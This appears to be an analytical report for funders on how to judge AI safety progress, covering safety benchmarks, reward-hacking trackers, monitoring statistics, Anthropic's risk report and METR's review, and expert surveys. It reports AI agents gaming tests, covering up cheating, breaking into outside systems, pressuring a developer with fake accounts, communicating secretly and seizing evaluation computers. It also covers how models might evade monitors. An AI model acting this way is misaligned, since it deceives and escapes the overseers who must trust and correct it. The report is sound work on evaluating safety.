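- users make 3.65 million queries a year
- a typical award is $31,591

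The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. But $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives very large awards less weight than an ordinary average would. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread they report, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and so is the expected cost. Rare, extreme losses matter even more for AI catastrophes, and there are no past cases to estimate them from.

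The harm a model could do also depends on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers who describe suicide attempts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave inadequate responses equally often, in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's model as for Anthropic's, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

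### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score may improve for reasons other than safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far safety benchmarks measure a model's general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most between models. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation.

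Finally, they compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
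| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The top three safety benchmarks were therefore at least as strongly correlated with capability as a typical capability benchmark. More capable models knew more about ethics but also flattered users more.

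Ren and colleagues define *safetywashing* as misrepresenting capability improvements as safety progress. For example, a developer could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and credit its safety team, even though the score would have risen without the team's work.

A safety benchmark can still measure something useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is probably safer for some purposes. A safety method could also raise a model's score without making the model more capable. For example, the Brier score, which is one way to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, so it is misleading for comparing them. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may still be a good way to compare methods on a single model. A low correlation doesn't show that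 a benchmark is good, since coin-toss scores would also have a correlation near zero.

The models in that analysis, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now old, and the benchmarks mostly asked questions or set short tasks. Some newer evidence covers agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheated in cybersecurity tests by going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models, with no clear link to capability. This fits the finding that behaviour often does not improve with capability in the way that knowledge does. But the evidence is very weak, because with five models, only a perfect match between the rankings for cheating and capability would be statistically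 significant at the usual 5% level.

### What a funder can learn from cheating rates

Agents also cheat outside cybersecurity tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write code to produce the answers an automated test checks for, or that tamper with the test itself. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on cheating and other hazards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

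This is a good comparative measure, because an outside organisation gave the models the same scenarios and recorded what they did. Funders can learn from it that capable agents can be built without frequent cheating, and that some developers could do much better. Campaigners for safer AI can see which companies to press, and businesses can avoid the worst models.

Small differences in cheating rates deserve less weight because a single scenario could produce them. If the 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others has a rate of 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra differs from the two Claude models by less than that, but the gap between these three models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for a single scenario to explain.

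The tracker does not show which strategy caused the differences. The models differ in size, training data and the tasks developers rewarded them for completing. Developers also put different amounts of work into closing loopholes in those tasks and into safety training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that models often learn to cheat when developers reward them for passing a check. Better checks during training may therefore explain much of the gap, and a company might introduce them just to please customers who want working code. A funder choosing between better checks and, say, interpretability would need to compare two copies of a model trained to differ in only one of these respects.

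Rankings also change with the test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in AISI's evaluations, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. AISI and Gray Swan tested different models on different tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. A company can also do well on one hazard and badly on another. On another part of Gray Swan's tracker, two Gemini 4 models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process.

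Some of the variation may come from how researchers detect cheating. AISI used an AI model as a monitor to read each run, and treats its figures as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss cases. MIRI notes that Thaman found that the model being tested gave an explicit reason for what it was doing in 72% of cheating episodes. A monitor that relied on such explanations would have more trouble detecting the other 28%.

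Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the field. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organisations that trust it. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results don't obviously favour its partners. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but Nvidia's models were among the worst for both cheating and hidden instructions.

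Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat every day. An agent with 1,000 opportunities like those in the tests would cheat about eight times at a rate of 0.8% and 628 times at 62.8%. Gray Swan also argues that cheating when little is at stake points to larger problems when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, since the same training could encourage both, but the tracker does not test it. A low rate might also be misleading if models recognise the tests.

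### How scores steer work

People often respond to a measure by improving whatever it counts. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In AI safety, this can affect how developers train models and which problems researchers choose.

Developers can train a model on material that resembles a test. In December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, developed with Microsoft and others. The package combines definitions of risks, tests for them and "targeted post-training", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. A developer can use it to find a weakness, train the model to correct it and measure the improvement. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but if the developer uses the same tests for the final check, the model may have improved only in situations that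 resemble them. A separate team could reduce this problem by writing new tests and keeping them secret until training is over.

Adding a second measure can also make a score harder to game. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusing harmful ones, so a related safety index from the company Artificial Analysis also includes legitimate requests. This removes the incentive to refuse everything, but it does not prevent ways of gaming the score that nobody has noticed.

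Benchmark scores can also change what a research field works on. *Scalable oversight* is research on how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two question sets used in this research had correlations of 78% and 89% with general capability. They argue that the benchmarks did not separate safety from accuracy, and that researchers increasingly used the term for work on improving mathematical performance. They do not show that the benchmarks caused this change, but researchers rewarded for higher accuracy have a clear reason to work on improving it.

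The same incentive can draw people away from problems that nobody measures. Suppose two dangers each carry an 8% risk of catastrophe, and each research team removes a fifth of the remaining risk from the danger it works on. If ten teams split evenly between the dangers, each risk falls to about 2.6%, for a total of 5.2%. Now suppose only one danger has a benchmark, and nine teams choose it because they can show results. The benchmark shows more progress than it would under an even split, because the measured risk falls to 1.1%, but the other risk is still 6.4%, so the total is higher, at about 7.5%.

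Funders can use the same effect to direct attention to a neglected problem. A good benchmark gives researchers a concrete goal and makes the problem more legible, in Wei Dai's sense, to company leaders. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Benchmarks are most promising for known gaps that researchers can measure reasonably well, such as the documented problems that only five of the 210 benchmarks address. Nobody can write a benchmark for a problem before finding it, so for unknown gaps, funders would have to pay people to explore without promising a better score.

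## Evidence from deployed systems

People use AI systems in far more ways than any benchmark covers, so ordinary use can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by early 2026. No catastrophe has followed, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely people would have been to see something different if the systems had been dangerous.

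### The rule of three

Suppose that every session with an AI system has the same small probability *p* of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* sessions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*). To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

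By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, if no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

A million sessions without a failure put the failure rate below about three in a million. At a billion sessions a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion clean sessions, or three days of use at that scale. Collecting that much data is much easier for a large company than making sure that the assumptions behind these estimates hold.

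For a global catastrophe, a year is a more natural trial than a session. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), gives a 95% upper limit of 53% a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk was that high, so four years without a catastrophe add very little to what people already thought.

### When the bound fails

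The rule of three assumes that monitoring catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). For example, if a monitor that catches one failure in ten finds none in a million sessions, there could still be up to 30,000 failures a day at a billion sessions a day, compared with 3,000 if the monitor caught every failure.

Anthropic's search for security incidents is an example of incomplete detection. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems on three occasions during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this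 search overlooked another set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which staff found only in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The estimated rate also depends on which sessions count as trials. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had little chance to break into anything. Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet in 141,000 transcripts. Three incidents occurred in those, or one in 47,000, which is more than 2,500 times the first rate.

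A model that waits for a good opportunity makes the same problem worse. Suppose a model would sabotage a safety experiment whenever it could do so undetected, and that it gets such an opportunity once in ten million sessions. There is a 90% chance that a million sessions would pass without sabotage. If the company then gave the model more access, so that an opportunity arose once in a thousand sessions, a billion sessions a day would lead to about a million acts of sabotage a day. The relevant number of trials is the number of opportunities, *k*. A record of no misbehaviour over *k* opportunities means the chance of misbehaviour at each one is below about 3/*k*, and if there have been no opportunities, the record sets no limit.

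Models may also be better at recognising such opportunities than their developers think. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may know more about how the company oversees them than its researchers believe. If so, the company would have less reason to believe that models cannot exploit gaps in its monitoring.

The count of clean sessions restarts when a company replaces its model. Ten million clean sessions with the old model give a bound of three in ten million, but the first 10,000 with the new one give a bound of three in 10,000, which is a thousand times as high. The company can reuse the old record only if it assumes that the new model behaves like the old one. This is reasonable for a minor update, but much less so for a model with important new abilities.

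Finally, sessions are not fully independent. All copies of a model share its faults, so a fault triggered by a particular date could appear in every copy that day, and earlier sessions, however many, would not have tested for it. Memory can also link sessions. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how an agent may store malicious content in one session and later treat it as legitimate knowledge.

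### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. These included Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which its staff already used heavily. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February and raised it one step, to "low", because of recent cybersecurity incidents, which involved real break-ins.

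The first of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence that Anthropic would detect. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic found no severe and pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which is good evidence that there was none if models cannot hide misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence if they can.

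A clean monitoring record is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring is less likely to reveal problems. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned. A clean record lowers that chance to 2.4% if monitoring would have revealed the problem 90% of the time, but only to about 17% if monitoring would have revealed it 20% of the time.

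Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. It is less confident that it could contain the damage if it is wrong, calling successful mitigation only "somewhat likely". It also lists ways its assessment could fail. For example, the models could recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they become larger.

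Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. The company analyses eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding a backdoor in code, and argues that the remaining risk is low. A record with no detected problems gives this claim little support, because monitors mostly look for dangers that somebody has listed and could easily miss others.

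### METR's October review

METR assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

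Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contains material missing from the public one, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers would therefore have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and they cannot check the examples themselves.

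Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but readers could not have known about a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

METR's access to evidence has varied, and so has its freedom to publish. METR could publish its whole review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, but it had seen little evidence, even after obtaining further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It saw much more for its November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for that study, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in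 October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

Mother Jones points out that outside evaluators' access still depends on company policies, and that bank examiners work to far stricter standards of independence. An evaluator who depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to criticise it. There is no obvious sign of this in METR's October conclusions, which were fairly critical.

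An earlier METR review shows when a lack of bad news is informative. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in May, but it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports was informative because Opus 4.6 was widely available, and people who had automated a whole field of research would probably have talked about it. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence that a model was not secretly sabotaging safety research.

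METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. One answer hardly matters, but concluding that there was no problem because nobody reported one is the same mistake on a larger scale.

### Who deserves credit for a good record

A model might cause no harm because it does not try to, because it tries but is not able to, or because safeguards stop it. These explanations fit the same clean record but lead to very different expectations about the next model. In this invented example, the risk is the product of the first three columns:

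| | Chance the model tries | Chance it is able | Chance safeguards miss it | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A now | 50% | 1% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Company B now | 5% | 40% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Company A with a more capable model | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Company B with a more capable model | 5% | 80% | 20% | 0.8% |

The two companies' records are indistinguishable today, but with the more capable model, A's risk is 40 times B's. The example may understate the risk for both companies, since a more capable model might also be better at evading safeguards.

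If METR is right that risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, Anthropic's record up to July is weak evidence that its alignment training or monitoring works. A funder should not treat it as a reason to support either strategy. The record also doesn't show that these strategies fail, because they may rarely have faced a serious test.

Checking each explanation separately would provide better evidence. If a model attempts something harmful and fails, its limited ability prevented the harm, rather than its alignment training. Staff can test safeguards by attacking them. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026 found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

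The effect of alignment training is harder to establish. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were in a test.

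Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thinks such questions will stay open until companies publish far more detail. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the evaluators' work for themselves. The main drawback is that details about how a company works may help its rivals build stronger models, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions.

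### Incidents and near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. The best-known AI case is the Hugging Face incident of 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that OpenAI was testing communicated secretly through message boards, broke into outside databases, covered up their cheating and eventually took over the computers running their evaluation.

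People disagree about how close this came to something much worse. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano argues that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The two critics still see reason for concern, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

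The two sides largely agree about what the agents did. To estimate risk from the incident, they would need to know how often similar incidents would lead to catastrophe. At a rate of one in ten, the world can expect a catastrophe for every ten such incidents, but if the rate is one in a million, the incidents are very little evidence of danger. None has led to catastrophe so far, so researchers cannot tell from the records which figure is closer.

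Incident records are much better at showing which safeguards failed. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and each test was connected to the internet when it was supposed to be isolated. A company can therefore justify checking every test environment for an internet connection before running a model, even if it doesn't know whether the model had bad intentions. The incidents are good evidence for this check, but only against a kind of failure that has already happened.

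### Failures that nobody records

Bengio and colleagues find large gaps in the evidence even for harms that are already common. There are many documented cases of people using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make intimate images without consent, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Documented cases can prove that a harm exists, but finding out whether a safeguard made it less common requires a count of all the cases, or a representative sample, from before and after the safeguard was introduced.

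Bengio and colleagues add that pre-release tests fill this gap less well than they used to, because models more often recognise the tests and exploit loopholes in them.

Kasneci and Kasneci are more concerned about failures that look like ordinary work. They think the most neglected failures look plausible, arise from several parts of a system together, build up over time, and weaken the people and institutions that would normally catch mistakes. For example, an AI research assistant may cite a real document that doesn't support its conclusion. A busy employee sees the citation, trusts the answer and puts it in a report without the original uncertainty. No single output looks dangerous, and nobody files an incident report.

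The term *calibration debt* describes a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. After a hundred good answers, a user may stop checking. A severe error is then more likely to go unnoticed, and because such errors are rare, users seldom have the experience that would make them careful again.

An incident record that includes only the errors reviewers catch can improve while the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious errors a month and reviewers catch 60. A year later it makes 150 a month, but the reviewers have grown complacent and catch only 30. Recorded errors have halved, even though missed errors have tripled from 40 to 120.

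Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who approve high-stakes decisions write the justification in their own words, and that organisations track safety over long periods of realistic use. An organisation could also plant known errors in the material its reviewers check and count how many they catch, which would show whether a fall in reports meant fewer errors or less attention. Kasneci and Kasneci make a good case for looking for quiet failures, but their paper is a perspective piece that does not estimate how common these failures are or show that they cause more harm than visible ones.

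### Comparing outcomes before and after a rule

Most measures for managing AI risk are still voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law. Researchers could compare outcomes before and after such a requirement takes effect, and use a place without it to estimate what would have happened anyway. Economists call this method *difference in differences*.

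Suppose AI fraud rises from 100 to 130 cases per million people in a country that adopts a rule, and from 100 to 150 in a similar country that does not. Comparing the two suggests that the rule prevented 20 cases per million, although someone who saw only the first country's figures might conclude that it failed. The estimate of 20 is sound only if fraud would have risen equally in both countries without the rule.

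That assumption is hard to defend for AI because developers sell the same models in many countries. If one country's law leads a company to change its model everywhere, the comparison country benefits too, and the law appears to have no effect. Some rules also change the measurements. A law that requires companies to report incidents will probably increase the number recorded, even if it makes systems safer.

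It is also hard to tell whether a strategy worked by comparing companies. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after a wave of misalignment incidents. If incidents now become less common, the slowdown may be the cause, but an unusually bad period is often followed by a more normal one without any change in policy. Because both companies slowed down, neither company can be used to estimate what would have happened at the other without a slowdown.

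Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries before and after the block began. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which used data on more than 8,000 people, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass such blocks rose. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on more than 36,000 people and found instead that the output of less experienced programmers briefly rose, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

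Their work shows that researchers can study an AI rule in this way when it starts suddenly and applies in only one country. But they measured productivity, not safety, and even though computers record that outcome automatically, the result changed with more data. A study of a safety rule would have to use an intermediate outcome, such as how quickly developers fix the dangerous flaws that outsiders report. It could test one step in the rule's theory of change if developers didn't make the same fixes everywhere.

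## What experts judge would help

No experiment or incident record compares whole strategies, so funders and governments often ask experts what would help. Four studies since 2023 have collected such judgements: a survey of technical researchers, a large panel on 24 kinds of AI risk, a workshop on AI security and a set of interviews. Their questions differed a lot, and only some of the answers can be checked.

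### Rating 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the broad categories that matched their expertise. For each area in those categories, they said on a scale of 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements:

- *Importance:* solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
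- *Tractability:* a further $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. These are some of the results, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
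| 2 | Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

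The top area's importance score comes from only three people. At least one other person rated its tractability but not its importance, and an importance rating of 3 from that person would have dropped the area to joint fourth. The result for hidden abilities is much more reliable, because 16 people rated that area and largely agreed. The 12 people who rated building verifiable and robust AI systems were deeply split. Their ratings had a variance of 2.6 for importance and 3.0 for tractability, compared with a little over 4 if half had given a 1 and half a 5.

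Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. They include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Their absence from the ranking reflects which experts replied, so it doesn't indicate how valuable these areas are.

The survey is also less useful for choosing between strategies than the ranking suggests. O'Brien and colleagues left out policy, so the scores can't be used to compare interpretability with regulation. Respondents rated importance on the assumption that researchers succeed and developers adopt the results, which are often the most doubtful steps in a theory of change. The ratings also don't separate harm from no effect. Someone who thinks an area would raise the risk can only strongly disagree that it would reduce it, and someone who expects no effect can give the same answer. One respondent worried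 in a written comment that the top-ranked area would also help developers build more capable systems, but the score can't reflect this.

The tractability statement favours work with visible results within two years. This may partly explain why evaluation, detection and monitoring make up nine of the 15 most promising areas, while most theoretical work ranks near the bottom.

### The Delphi panel on 24 risks

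In the *Delphi method*, organisers ask experts for their estimates and reasons, show everyone an anonymous summary of the replies, and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous colleague. Seeing the reasons helps separate real disagreements from misunderstandings of the question.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

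They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The average probability of a catastrophic outcome changed as follows:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Approximate share of risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
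| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

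The study's bar for "catastrophic" is far below human extinction, so a 21% chance of catastrophe here is much less alarming than a 21% chance of extinction would be. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of over $100 billion or a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. In a comment on discrimination, one panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years.

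MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is a strong case for action if the panellists mostly had mass deaths in mind rather than financial losses, which would make it weaker. The averages don't show which they meant, because they gave one figure for all kinds of harm.

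The effect of mitigations is even harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and accept that the panellists may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured compulsory testing of models and another a voluntary code, so the panel did not assess either policy. Calling the efforts "cost-effective" also implies that they work, so it is unsurprising that the expected harm fell for all 24 risks.

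The figure for competition started lower than the one for dangerous capabilities but fell by a larger share, which suggests that the panellists thought competition was easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger falls could also reflect mitigations already under way or a higher starting point, though the latter does not explain this case.

Averages can conceal large disagreements. An average of 20% could mean that every panellist answered 20%, or that a quarter answered 65% and the rest 5%. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinion. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment.

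The world's largest companies do not seem to share the panel's priorities. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the panel's ratings with the AI risks these companies acknowledge and found no clear relationship. Under the mitigation scenario, the rank correlation was −0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.20). Companies may mainly acknowledge threats to their own business, so this doesn't show that either group is wrong.

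### When the most important work is not the cheapest

The Delphi panel rated how bad each risk is, but a funder also needs to know how hard it would be to do something about it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimated both for projects in AI security, which includes protecting models from theft and containing AI agents that might attack the systems they run on. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of each project, and seven other experts estimated the effort required. The researchers then counted existing efforts and calculated:

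Cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit equally among everyone working on a project. If three teams already exist, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing, which protects models and data while in use | 42.73 | 0.02 |
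| Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for expert teams that test security by attacking it | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A public hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance. The resource hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness, but its importance score was less than a fifth of the strategy's. Before the researchers merged similar projects, only the auditing protocols ranked in the top ten of the 68 projects on both measures. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by Irregular, an AI security company that co-wrote the agenda, explains that the cheapest improvements are basic shared tools that the field lacks, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or difficult technical research.

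This distinction is useful for anyone deciding where to add resources. A small charity could build the hub but could not adopt a national deterrence strategy. The exercise is also one of the few in which experts scored government policy and technical research on the same scale, though it covered only security.

The exact rankings depend heavily on a few individual ratings. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. This scale reasonably treats the best projects as worth far more than good ones, and its negative value allows for harmful ones. But with 14 raters, changing one rating from 4 to 5 adds 6.4 points to a project's average. Two such changes would move the project ranked tenth in importance above the first. The conversion can also hide warnings of harm. If nine people gave a project the lowest rating and one gave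 it the highest, its average would still be positive.

Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells security testing and auditing, and could profit if people followed the agenda's recommendations. Its staff helped design the method, and two of the three most cost-effective projects, the auditing protocols and the testing specifications, involve such services. Independent experts gave the importance ratings, and RAND, a research organisation that co-wrote the agenda, had reviewers look for bias. These steps help, but it would be more reassuring if a group with nothing to sell repeated the exercise.

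O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also rated confidential computing as important (4.57) but less tractable (3.43). This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one small workshop, although the two groups may have got their views from the same people.

### Asking how favoured work might backfire

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them which research or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire, a question the other studies mostly left out.

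Six interviewees favoured mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, but two were negative about it. Four preferred tests of a model's outward behaviour, and four favoured work on governance. These counts cover only people who raised a subject, so the rest did not necessarily disagree. The interviews also recorded views at only one point in time. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey about a year later, the analysis of features and circuits, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, ranked 60th out of 76.

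McLean often narrowed the question about backfire to whether the work could speed up AI capabilities. Many participants objected that almost any useful safety research could do so, and that the alternative seemed to be doing none. Ajeya Cotra separated work that only makes AI more powerful from work that greatly improves people's ability to understand and control it. She thought the second kind was worth doing even if it sped up AI progress.

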